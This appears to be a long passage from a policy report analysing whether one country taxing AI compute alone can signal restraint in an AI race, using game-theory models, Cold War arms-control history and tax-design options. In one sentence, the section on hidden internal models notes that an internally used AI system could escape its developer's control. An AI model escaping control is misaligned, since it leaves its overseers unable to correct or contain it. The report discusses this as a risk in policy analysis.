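Most of the earlier calculations assume that the rival knows about the tax and adjusts to it. This assumption matters little in the lottery contest, because an evenly matched rival that reduces its effort after a 50% tax restores only about one percentage point of the taxing country's chance of winning. It matters much more in the very decisive race modelled by Emery-Xu and colleagues, where an evenly matched rival takes more care only if it can see the gap that the tax has opened.

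A country in the lead may prefer that its rival not notice the tax. In the lottery contest, a lagging rival that learns of the tax speeds up, which lowers the leader's chance of winning by about two percentage points more than the same tax would if unnoticed. Making the tax public helps the leader only if the rival slows down when it is less threatened, as in *Racing to Ruin* by Fudenberg and Koh, where a side that hurries risks everything it already has.

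How long the rival expects the tax to last matters because data centres and research programmes take years to plan. If the rival expects the next government to repeal the tax, it has reason to keep building for the race that would follow repeal.

### A public tax and a private pledge

A pledge to slow down requires no sacrifice to make, outsiders can't easily check it, and several leading American companies have already weakened theirs. A tax leaves more evidence because the legislature publishes the rate, the treasury reports the revenue, and customers see the price of computing power go up.

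Tax revenue gives a rough measure of effort. In the lottery contest, a 50% tax in a country that started level with its rival raises 0.08V. Dividing that by the tax rate gives 0.16V, the amount the country's developers spend on effort, excluding the tax. A foreign analyst could try the same calculation with published accounts.

The calculation misses any work that the tax doesn't cover. If military projects are exempt, lower revenue could mean that developers have slowed down or that they have moved work into the exempt category. Subsidies can be an even bigger problem because they can cancel the tax. If a 50% tax raises the price of compute from 1 to 1.5, a subsidy worth a third of the new price brings it back to 1, and the tax gives developers no reason to slow down. The subsidy could be cheap electricity or generous government contracts, which are much harder to measure than a tax rate.

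Doubts about secret state programmes are the hardest to remove. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that a country would have to show both that its known AI systems are harmless to others and that it has no secret ones. Showing that it has no secret systems might mean letting outsiders track large amounts of computing power inside the country. A tax on private developers is not evidence of what a government laboratory is doing, and foreign governments may not distinguish private developers from the state. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's capabilities as an extension of American state power.

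### When news of a stop arrives late

The second half of *Racing to Ruin* drops the assumption that each firm immediately sees the other stop, and has each firm find out after a random delay instead. Until the competitor finds out, the firm that stopped falls further behind and still risks being ruined by a disaster the competitor's work causes.

If the delay is long enough, stopping first never pays, and there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Equilibria in which both stop exist as well, so slow detection makes ruin possible without making it inevitable. In an example with a constant hazard, the average delay has to exceed

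(λ − α + β)/(rα)

where λ is the hazard, α is how fast a firm's profits grow with its own progress, β is how fast they shrink with its competitor's, and r is the rate at which it discounts the future. With the paper's values (λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and r = 0.1) the limit is 15 units of time. Racing in that example brings a disaster after one unit on average, so detection would have to be extremely slow. The limit is shorter for impatient firms and for less dangerous technologies.

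When detection is faster than this, both firms always stop eventually. Each would still rather stop second, so they may go past the point where they would stop with perfect information. Fudenberg and Koh show that this excess shrinks towards zero as detection speeds up.

Doubt about the other side's character does more damage than delay. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may be facing a competitor that will never stop, whatever happens. The result depends on how likely each thinks it is that the other is willing to stop:

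- **Low trust:** neither firm ever stops.
- **Medium trust:** willing firms may both stop at once, or may race forever. Neither will go first.
- **High trust:** stopping first can pay, and the chance that two willing firms race forever falls quickly as trust rises.

The table gives the boundaries between these zones for the same example. The percentages are calculated here from the paper's formulas.

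| Average delay before the other side learns of a stop | Trust below which neither side ever stops | Trust above which stopping first can pay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 8% |

Suppose each side thinks there is about an 8% chance (odds of 0.09 to 1) that the other is willing to stop. If the average delay is above about 2.3, they can still stop together on an agreed date. If it is between 0.56 and about 2.3, neither ever stops. Below 0.56, a side can gain by stopping first.

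As detection gets faster, it hurts at first because each side is more tempted to break a plan to stop together. A side can keep racing until it sees that the other has stopped, and it loses less by waiting if it will find out sooner. Once detection is fast enough, a side that stops first can expect a willing competitor to follow soon, so going first becomes worthwhile. Even with instant detection, two willing sides would have up to a 30% chance of racing forever at this level of trust.

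A country that taxes alone is going first, so the last column applies to it, and in that column faster detection always helps. The harmful range would matter to two countries that planned to slow down on the same day.

The percentages are a poor guide to real governments. They come from an example so dangerous that each side wants to stop if the other does. In that example, a side that receives news of its competitor stopping knows that the competitor has stopped for good, whereas a rival would learn much less from news of a tax.

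### When developers hide their best models

AI companies often use models internally before releasing them. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it, during which the other firm can't see the model. A firm that has promised to advance only as fast as safety research does can then sprint in secret. If the safe speed is half of full speed, a firm that sprints through a lag of six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work, and keeps that lead even if the other firm starts sprinting as soon as it finds out.

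The lag makes no difference when the danger is so low that the firms wouldn't pace anyway, or so high that each firm does best by pacing whatever the other firm does. Between those levels, pacing lasts only if the lag is short. With the numbers used earlier for this model, including a constant hazard of 0.9, plus a discount rate of 3, the longest lag that still allows pacing is 0.61 units of time. That is a little over half the average time to a disaster for a firm above the safety threshold. If the hazard is 0.6, the limit falls to 0.09. Both limits are calculated here from the paper's condition.

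Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing internal progress before deployment, perhaps through outside evaluators who work inside the company, such as the research group METR. Between countries, the rival would also have to trust the evaluators. The rival can learn from a tax what computing power costs in the taxing country, but not how much progress the laboratories there have made.

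The model may understate the problem because it assumes that a hidden system is harmless until its developer deploys it. A system used only internally can also escape its developer's control.

### What makes restraint credible

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. This differs from a promise to slow down, but a rival has similar reasons to doubt both. The temptation to break the promise grows as the technology becomes more powerful, and the officials who made it may change their minds or leave office.

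Their answer draws on costly signals, a costly signal being an action that burdens a state enough to reveal its intentions or change its incentives. A private assurance is "cheap talk" because a state with bad intentions can give it just as easily. The table lists the main options they discuss.

| Way to show restraint | What it costs the state | Why a rival may still doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Make a public promise | Its reputation, if it breaks the promise | Voters may not mind a broken promise to an adversary, and a dominant state may not need a good reputation |
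| Spend resources now, or commit to spending them later | The resources, whatever it does afterwards | An aggressive state would pay too, to avoid an attack while it grows stronger |
| Put assets in escrow, such as AI chips held abroad | The assets, if it breaks the promise | The assets may be worth too little, or the state may seize them back |
| Build AI systems that can't or won't help to attack other countries | Useful research that the same limits would block | Nobody can yet do this reliably, and outsiders can't easily check it |
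| Give Congress more control over the use of force | Speed and secrecy | The law may leave exceptions, for example for covert action |

Spending money is weak evidence that a government will keep its promise. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 10 by breaking its promise. A penalty of 6 for breaking it would be too small to stop the government, but a penalty of 12 would be enough. Paying 12 in advance would not stop it, because that money is gone whether or not it keeps the promise, and it would still gain 10 by breaking it.

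A tax is somewhat better evidence of caution than throwing money away, though this is an inference, not Patell and Guest's claim. The treasury keeps the revenue, so the country mainly gives up speed. A government determined to win the race whatever the consequences values speed more than a cautious one does, so the tax hurts it more and it is less likely to pass one to appear cautious. The evidence weakens if the revenue goes back to the developers. The tax also carries no penalty for repeal, so although the time already lost shows what the present government wanted, it doesn't bind the next one.

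Ideally, the rival should believe that the tax will last as long as the rival also holds back, and no longer. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a rival may hold back only because the other side could start racing again, so a tax it believed to be permanent could remove its reason to hold back.

The rival also does not need to be certain. Patell and Guest argue that a modest increase in confidence may be enough when an adversary already doubts that the worst will happen, and that a promise may need to hold only until the balance of power changes.

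### Small steps that invite an answer

During the Cold War, the psychologist Charles Osgood worked out a way to build such confidence, called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction (GRIT). One side announces a small conciliatory step, carries it out and invites the other to respond. According to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), each step should be small and reversible enough not to endanger the country, but large enough to convince the adversary that something has changed. If the adversary responds, the next step can be bigger.

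According to *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), Osgood told a student disarmament group that a good initiative was "in itself peaceful and offers a template for equivalent activities on the other side". His examples included withdrawing from some foreign bases. A tax on AI developers fits this definition, since the rival could pass one too.

Bunn and Holloway (1998), in *Arms Control without Treaties?*, compare GRIT with two other strategies. In tit-for-tat, a country takes one step without asking for anything and goes further only if its rival follows. In conditional reciprocity, it specifies what the rival must do in return and acts only if the rival does it. With an AI tax, a government using GRIT might start at 10%, announce that it planned to raise the rate, and invite the rival to slow down in whatever way it preferred. A government using conditional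 reciprocity would offer to tax at 10% if the rival did the same.

Some evidence suggests that the invitation matters. Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, had people play 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. A programmed opponent that followed GRIT drew more cooperation than one that played tit-for-tat. Bunn and Holloway report that statistical studies of relations between states also favour GRIT, because a single friendly act without a request seems too weak to overcome the inertia of a rival's bureaucracy.

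In the lottery contest, a 10% tax leads an evenly matched rival to cut its effort by only about 0.2%. Since a small tax hardly changes the rival's incentives, it would have to work as a first step by changing what the rival thinks of the taxing country.

### What happened in earlier cases

| Dates | First step | Other side's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958–61 | The Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests in March 1958 | The United States stopped in November, on condition that the Soviet Union did not test | The Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States soon afterwards |
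| 1969 | The United States renounced biological weapons in November | The Soviet Union joined a treaty banning them in 1972 | The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme |
| 1985–87 | The Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests in August 1985 | The United States kept testing | The Soviet Union resumed in February 1987 |
| 1991 | The United States announced on September 27 that it would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons | The Soviet Union announced wider withdrawals eight days later | Both brought home thousands of weapons |

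Both governments meant the first test moratorium to help them negotiate a permanent ban. But the talks failed amid mutual suspicion and arguments about inspections on each other's territory, according to Bunn and Holloway. The Soviet Union justified its return to testing by pointing to France, which had started its own tests in 1960. An understanding between two countries can therefore break down over what a third one does.

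The biological weapons case is the most discouraging for a country that hopes its restraint alone will convince a rival. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme and had the stockpile destroyed. The 1972 treaty did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union built a huge secret programme, which President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Ken Alibek, who had helped to run it, later recalled that he and his colleagues didn't believe Nixon's announcement and took it for a cover story.

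Mikhail Gorbachev extended his 1985 moratorium on nuclear tests several times while the United States carried out more than 20. The Reagan administration argued that the Soviet Union had just completed its own series of tests, and that American weapons needed testing to stay reliable. Gorbachev announced another one-year halt in October 1991. Congress restricted American testing a year later, and Bunn and Holloway count no American tests after 1992. Gorbachev took much the same step both times, but relations between the two countries had improved enormously by the second.

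Good relations also helped the 1991 withdrawals. President Bush suggested that the Soviet Union reciprocate but didn't insist, and he could have reversed his order if he had disliked the answer. He planned to dismantle more than 3,000 warheads, and Gorbachev's reply covered more than 10,000 weapons. Both leaders also had another reason to act: the Soviet Union was falling apart, and weapons scattered across its republics might have ended up in other hands.

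Bunn and Holloway conclude that conditional reciprocity has been the most reliable way to get a response. President Kennedy used it in June 1963, when he halted atmospheric tests for as long as the Soviet Union did the same, and a treaty followed within months. They also think secret talks came before all the successful conditional steps of the 1960s. Conditional restraint is a poor model for a one-sided tax, since a government that taxes only if its rival does too isn't taxing alone. The main exception to the success of conditional steps was Gorbachev's decision in December 1988 to cut 500,000 troops without demanding anything in return. They credit it with more important long-term results than any other step they studied, though it exposed him to fierce criticism at home.

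### Why weapons are an imperfect guide

A president can order warheads home and count them when they arrive, but a government that taxes private AI developers doesn't control how they respond. The developers may pay the tax without slowing down, so the rival has to judge the companies' behaviour as well as the government's intentions.

Restraint with weapons was also easier to see than restraint with AI. Seismographs can detect nuclear tests from far away, and satellites can monitor missile sites, but a data centre training a more powerful model looks much like one serving customers. Biological research, which is also easy to hide, may be a closer parallel to AI.

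The Cold War steps also weakened a country's competitive position less than a tax on AI developers would. After the 1991 withdrawals each side still had thousands of long-range nuclear weapons, so neither became much easier to attack. Osgood wanted steps that a country could reverse. A government can repeal a tax, but it can't give its developers back a year of lost research, and being first may decide the race.

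Finally, the rival may not recognise a tax as restraint. Nikita Khrushchev cut the Soviet armed forces by more than two million men between 1953 and 1961. According to Bunn and Holloway, the Eisenhower administration dismissed the cuts as propaganda forced by economic conditions and offered nothing in return. A rival could read an AI tax the same way, especially one like the House bill's token tax, whose rate would rise with American unemployment.

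## Would a government choose to tax alone, and can design limit the handicap?

A government that wanted only to win the race cheaply would tax its developers alone if it was behind, but not if it was ahead. Fear of a disaster can give a government that is ahead a reason to tax alone too, although both countries usually gain more by taxing together. Design can reduce the handicap, but a tax that developers can easily avoid also slows them less.

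### Why a government might subsidise instead

Barbara Spencer and James Brander showed in 1983 that a government can gain by subsidising its own firm's research when that firm has a foreign competitor. The subsidy commits the firm to investing and producing more. The foreign firm responds by producing less, so profits move to the subsidising country. A tax on research would do the reverse, moving profits to the foreign firm's country.

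Eaton and Grossman (1986), in *Optimal trade and industrial policy under oligopoly*, found that the best policy depends on how the firms compete. They considered a single domestic firm that exports everything it makes. A subsidy is often best if firms choose how much to produce, while a tax is generally best if they choose prices. The tax helps because it leads the domestic firm to charge more, and the foreign firm then raises its own price. If each firm correctly predicts the other's response, the government does best to neither tax nor subsidize.

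AI developers compete in both ways. They set prices for access to their models, so a tax on sales could in principle soften a price war. But Chinese developers give many of their models away as downloads, so they have few prices to raise. Competition to build an advanced system first is closer to Spencer and Brander's research contest, and a tax on compute falls on this kind of competition.

Barrett (1994), in *Strategic Environmental-Policy and International-Trade*, asked the same question about pollution. Governments may help their exporters by setting standards so weak that tightening them would cost less than the damage it prevented. A subsidy for exports or research would help exporters more efficiently. Under some forms of competition, a government does best with strong standards. In AI, a research subsidy is a poor substitute for weak standards. A government can subsidise a steelmaker's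 research without producing more smoke, but if AI research is itself the source of danger, subsidising it cancels the tax.

In the lottery contest, a one-sided tax helps a laggard but not a leader if the government keeps the revenue and cares only about the prize and the real cost of pursuing it. The best tax rate for such a government is 1 − c<sub>B</sub>/c<sub>A</sub> (derived here from the contest formulas). For a leader, this rate is negative, so the government would subsidize its developers. If the leader's costs were 80% of its rival's, its government would pay a quarter of its developers' costs.

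### When the government also fears a disaster

A tax lowers the two countries' total effort, which matters to a government if racing can cause a disaster that harms its own country. Suppose each unit of effort by either side adds an expected damage of h to the taxing country. The rival's unit cost is still 1, so an h of 0.2 means that each dollar the rival spends on the race does 20 cents of expected harm. If developers on both sides ignore this harm, the taxing country's best rate becomes

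2/(1 − h) − 1/c<sub>A</sub> − 1

The table applies this formula, which is also derived here, to the three starting positions used earlier.

| Country A before the tax | Best policy, h = 0 | Best policy, h = 0.2 | Best policy, h = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, with half its rival's costs | 100% subsidy | 50% subsidy | 33% tax |
| Level | No tax | 50% tax | 133% tax |
| Laggard, with 1.5 times its rival's costs | 33% tax | 83% tax | 167% tax |

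A country level with its rival wants some tax if it fears disaster at all. A leader gains from a small tax only if h exceeds the gap between the two countries' win probabilities. The leader in the table wins 67% of the time and its rival 33%, so h must exceed 0.33. At that threshold, the expected damage before the tax is worth 22% of the prize, which could be a 22% chance of a disaster as bad as winning is good, or a 4.4% chance of one five times as bad.

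These rates are based on the assumption that a unit of effort is equally dangerous in both countries. A leader with a more reckless rival has less reason to tax, because the lagging rival speeds up in response.

### Restraint alone as the worst outcome

Even a government that gains by taxing alone might gain more if its rival taxed too. The next table compares two games in which each country either holds back or races. The first, calculated for this report, is the lottery contest with both countries starting level and no risk of disaster. Holding back in that game means adopting a 50% tax. The second is the agreement game in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, where holding back means pausing.

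| Payoff to one country when | 50% tax, lottery contest | Pause, Gan's game |
|---|---|---|
| Only the other holds back | 0.36V | 3.2 |
| Both hold back | 0.333V | 2.5 |
| Neither holds back | 0.25V | 1.0 |
| Only this country holds back | 0.24V | 0.6 |

The tax and pause games are both prisoner's dilemmas, so each country gains by racing although both would prefer mutual restraint. In both games, a country does worst when it holds back alone. A country that taxes alone loses only 4% of what it would have had in an untaxed race, while one that pauses alone loses 40%.

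Gan builds the payoffs from the value of surviving, set at 1, and the value of strategic control, set at 4. In a race, each country has half the control and a 60% chance of avoiding disaster, and spends 0.8, for a payoff of 1.0. A country that pauses alone halves the risk of disaster, giving it an 80% chance of avoiding one, and spends only 0.2, but it gives up all control and its payoff falls to 0.6.

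The ordering depends heavily on those two values, which Gan chose as illustrations because there is no evidence to base them on. If survival were worth more than 3 instead of 1, pausing alone would be better than a mutual race (calculated here from Gan's payoffs). If it were worth more than 8, a country would do best to pause whatever its rival did.

Between 3 and 8, the game becomes the game of chicken described earlier. A government that fears disaster this much also loses its best threat, which is to race again if its rival secretly advances. Gan shows that a country will do this only if it prefers a mutual race to waiting, and above 3 it does not.

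Gan's separate simulation of development makes acting alone look safer than these payoffs might imply. A 12-month halt by both countries brings the total risk of catastrophe to 27%, compared with 29% if only the leader halts. Halting together helps more over longer periods, when a leader that halted alone would be overtaken. If both halt for 24 months, the risk falls to 7% when the first country to finish ends the danger, but only to 79% when each country's system stays dangerous until that country finishes.

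Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American policy research organisation RAND, reach the same ordering with fewer parts. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less into reducing risk. The country that reaches AGI first gets A and the other gets B. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates has a probability x, below one half, of getting there first. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when

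(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

When c is larger than that, the countries instead face a coordination game in which each wants to keep to the baseline as long as the other does.

For example, with invented values of 10 for A, 2 for B and 0.3 for x, the dividing line is c = 1.6. Mutual restraint is worth 6, a mutual race 6 − c, and restraint alone 4.4 − c, so restraint alone is the worst of the three however large c is. This result assumes that one reckless country is as dangerous as two. If c were halved when only one country accelerated, restraint alone would be better than a mutual race once the full c exceeded 3.2. The case for taxing alone therefore depends on whether one country's restraint removes any danger.

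Root (2026), also at RAND, is more pessimistic about competition without a disaster. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the United States and China, and each country's dominant choice is to sabotage the other, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Root finds that repeating the game makes this worse, whereas Abraham and colleagues find that repetition can support cooperation. Both find that cooperation becomes more feasible once the countries take catastrophic risk seriously.

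### When a state would pause even if its rival raced

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* challenges the view that a pause is against a country's interests. Roussel and colleagues identify four situations, depending on how bad each state thinks a disaster would be. In "Preemption", both race. In "Trust", each will pause if the other does, so it is stable for both to pause or for both to race. In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races. In "Safe Harmony", both pause.

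They mainly argue that a moratorium can serve a state's own interests if the disaster is bad enough. Their formulas also cover a state that pauses while its rival races, but the disaster usually has to be much worse for pausing alone to be worthwhile. The table shows how bad the disaster must be, as a multiple of the value of winning safely. The first row repeats the earlier calculation, and the other two, also calculated for this report, each change one assumption.

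| Assumptions | State with an 80% chance of winning if both act alike | Level state | State with a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loser gets nothing, and a small lead matters a lot | 2.9 | 8.9 | 14.8 |
| Loser gets nothing, and a small lead matters less | 0.3 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| Loser gets 30% of the value of winning, and a small lead matters a lot | 1.8 | 5.9 | 10.0 |

A clear leader has the strongest reason to pause alone, the opposite of the result in the lottery contest without a disaster. A leader can absorb the loss of speed, and its own system is the most likely source of the disaster. Even so, pausing cuts its chance of winning from 80% to 47% under the first set of assumptions.

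Roussel and colleagues argue that these conditions may be closer to being met than people assume, because concern about AI is growing. They cite surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. They also cite polling in which 64% of Americans thought developers should not build superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. These surveys show that people worry about disaster, but not how much worse a government thinks disaster would be than losing the race. The polling also covers only Americans, so it helps little in predicting what Beijing would do. Two of the authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which published the call for a ban that the paper defends.

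A tax falls between the model's two choices. Roussel and colleagues expect a third choice, continuing with more attention to safety, to be rational only under very specific circumstances. They also note that governments are not single actors. Elections every four years may reward an American president for short-term decisions that hurt the country later.

### Taxing the place or the owner

A government can tax the compute inside its borders, or it can tax its own developers on the compute they use anywhere. The first tax is easier to avoid. Faivre and Cen warn that data-centre taxes, especially those tied to a location, encourage companies to move computation to another state or country. They expect less relocation if several jurisdictions adopt the tax together, but do not estimate how much computing would move.

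In the lottery contest, relocation caps the taxing country's unit cost, because developers will not pay more in tax than moving would cost them. The table shows the effect of a 50% tax when the countries start level. All the figures, including the assumed moving costs and price changes, are illustrations calculated for this report.

| What the tax does | Taxing country's win probability | Total effort |
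|---|---|---|
| No tax | 50% | 0.50V |
| Developers cannot avoid it | 40% | 0.40V |
| Developers can move their compute abroad at 10% extra cost | 48% | 0.48V |
| Developers cannot avoid it, and the rival's compute becomes 10% cheaper | 38% | 0.42V |

When developers can easily move their compute abroad, most of the handicap disappears, but so does most of the slowdown. The treasury collects nothing from compute that has moved, so the money for safety work is lost too.

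The fourth case resembles carbon leakage, in which a climate policy in one country raises emissions elsewhere. This may happen because factories move, or because the regulated country burns less fuel, which lowers the world price and leads other countries to burn more. Similarly, a tax that reduced American demand for chips could make them cheaper for China, unless export restrictions kept China from buying them.

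Economists have studied this problem for decades. Xing and Kolstad (1996), in *Environment and Trade*, reviewed 20 years of work that included research on how regulation affects where polluting industries locate. *Strategic Environmental Policy Under Free Trade with Transboundary Pollution* shows in theory that leakage alone can lead countries to relax their rules, even when they aren't trying to influence the terms of trade. Fixed limits on pollution avoid this race to the bottom, but internationally tradable permits do so only if the pollution harms every country in the same way wherever it occurs.

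A worldwide AI disaster would come close to that exception, but local harms from data centres would not. In the same analysis, limits on quantity rank above policies that work through prices. If that held for AI, a cap on compute would be better than a tax, but the theory is about trade in polluting goods and does not include a race.

A tax based on ownership would still apply if an American developer moved its compute to a data centre in another country, so it would keep the whole slowdown and the handicap that results. The developer could still respond by moving its headquarters or splitting into several companies. Faivre and Cen warn more generally that small changes in a tax can trigger large reorganisations.

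A third possibility is to tax sales to customers in the taxing country, whichever country the seller comes from. This avoids the handicap because it reduces the prize for both sides instead of raising one side's costs. If half the prize came from those customers and the tax took 20% of that half, both countries would cut their effort by 10% and neither would become more likely to win (calculated here).

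Faivre and Cen agree that consumption taxes are harder to escape by moving, but point out that a tax on tokens misses the training and research that produce new models. Customers could also avoid it by running downloaded models themselves. Many of the leading downloadable models are Chinese, so a token tax might send business to the rival it was meant to treat equally.

### Returning the money as support for safety

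The government could use the revenue to subsidize compute for safety work. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a tax on all compute raises the prices of safety and capability compute together, while the subsidy lowers only the price of safety compute. The table uses the earlier example with θ = 0, which means that greater capability does not make safety harder to achieve. The figures come from solving the model's equations for this report.

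| Design of a 50% tax | Win probability | Disaster risk from the taxing country's system | Risk that at least one system causes a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 50% | 5.0% | 9.8% |
| On all compute | 45% | 5.8% | 10.4% |
| On capability compute only | 45% | 5.1% | 9.7% |
| On capability compute, with safety compute at half price | 45% | 4.0% | 8.8% |

Exempting safety compute removes almost all the danger the tax adds. The half-price discount makes the system safer than it was before the tax, but would use about 70% of the revenue. The handicap does not change at this θ.

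If θ is 2, so that more capable systems are much harder to make safe, returning the money also reduces the handicap. The revenue would pay for a 40% discount on safety compute. The taxing country would then win 49% of the time, compared with 46% under a tax on all compute, and its system's risk would be 3.9% instead of 4.7%. Cheaper safety work lets its developers build a more capable system while accepting less risk.

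Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, in *Racing to Safety* (2026), propose something similar without a general tax on capability. They would give developers a tax credit for safety research, reward customers who buy secure products, and take back tax benefits from unsafe developers to pay for public safety work. They argue that this could make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable, which would answer the objection that regulation hurts only American companies. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* also favours rewards, such as tax credits, over penalties.

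A low rate might raise enough money. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel write that AI labs invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. If the ratio were 50 to 1, a 2% tax on capability spending would raise as much as the labs now spend on safety. In the lottery contest, a 2% tax would lower an evenly matched country's chance of winning by only half a percentage point.

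No country has yet tested these proposals and calculations. Safety and capability research use the same chips, so developers would have a reason to describe capability work as safety work. Faivre and Cen see the same problem in any tax that separates AI activities from other activities. They add that unless the law reserves the revenue for a purpose, the government may spend it on something else. Public grants for safety research would be easier to audit than a discount, and if researchers published their results, the rival could use them too.

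### A rate that depends on the rival

A conditional tax starts low and rises only if the rival adopts a similar one. Unlike a fixed tax, it gives the rival a reason to join, because the taxing country's costs depend on the rival's choice.

If one of two level countries in the lottery contest imposes a fixed 50% tax, its rival gets 0.36V by staying out and 0.333V by matching the tax, so it stays out. If the first country instead imposes a 10% tax that rises by law to 50% once the rival adopts a 50% tax, the rival gets 0.274V by staying out and 0.333V by adopting the tax, so it should adopt it. While the first country waits for the rival to decide, it loses only about 0.2% of the 0.25V it would get with no tax. All the figures in this example were calculated for this report.

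A leader could make the same offer to a laggard. A laggard whose costs are twice the leader's gets 0.126V by refusing and 0.185V by agreeing. It would gain very slightly by matching even a fixed 50% tax, because in this model a laggard benefits from committing to spend less.

The rival might instead pass the tax and secretly refund it to its developers. If nobody noticed, a level rival would get 0.36V. If the first country discovered the refund in time and dropped its own tax, the rival would be back at 0.25V. A 24% chance of discovery would be enough to make cheating unprofitable. In Gan's example of a mutual pause, the corresponding figure is 32%.

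Even imperfect monitoring can therefore deter cheating, but each country must be willing to pay for it. In Gan's example, inspectors have less time to catch a cheat as computing power grows, and after 18.9 months the monitoring needed costs more than cooperation is worth. If both countries verifiably do the same safety research, the agreement can last 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months. These figures are for a freeze on development, so they do not apply directly to a tax, but secretly refunding a tax would also become more valuable as computing power grows.

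A threat to drop the tax also works better while AGI is still some way off, because the countries then have more future cooperation to lose. In the repeated version of the game by Abraham and colleagues, AGI may arrive in any round and end the game. Each country keeps to the baseline pace until the other accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. This can sustain cooperation if another round is likely and restraint brings greater benefits in the meantime.

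There is no direct evidence on conditional AI taxes. The closest evidence is the Cold War record, in which conditional steps drew a response more reliably than most unconditional ones. Faivre and Cen note that the US Congress can approve major tax bills by a simple majority, so such a tax may be easier to pass there than other AI laws. But a later majority could repeal the tax in the same way, so the rival would have to trust the next Congress as well as the present one.
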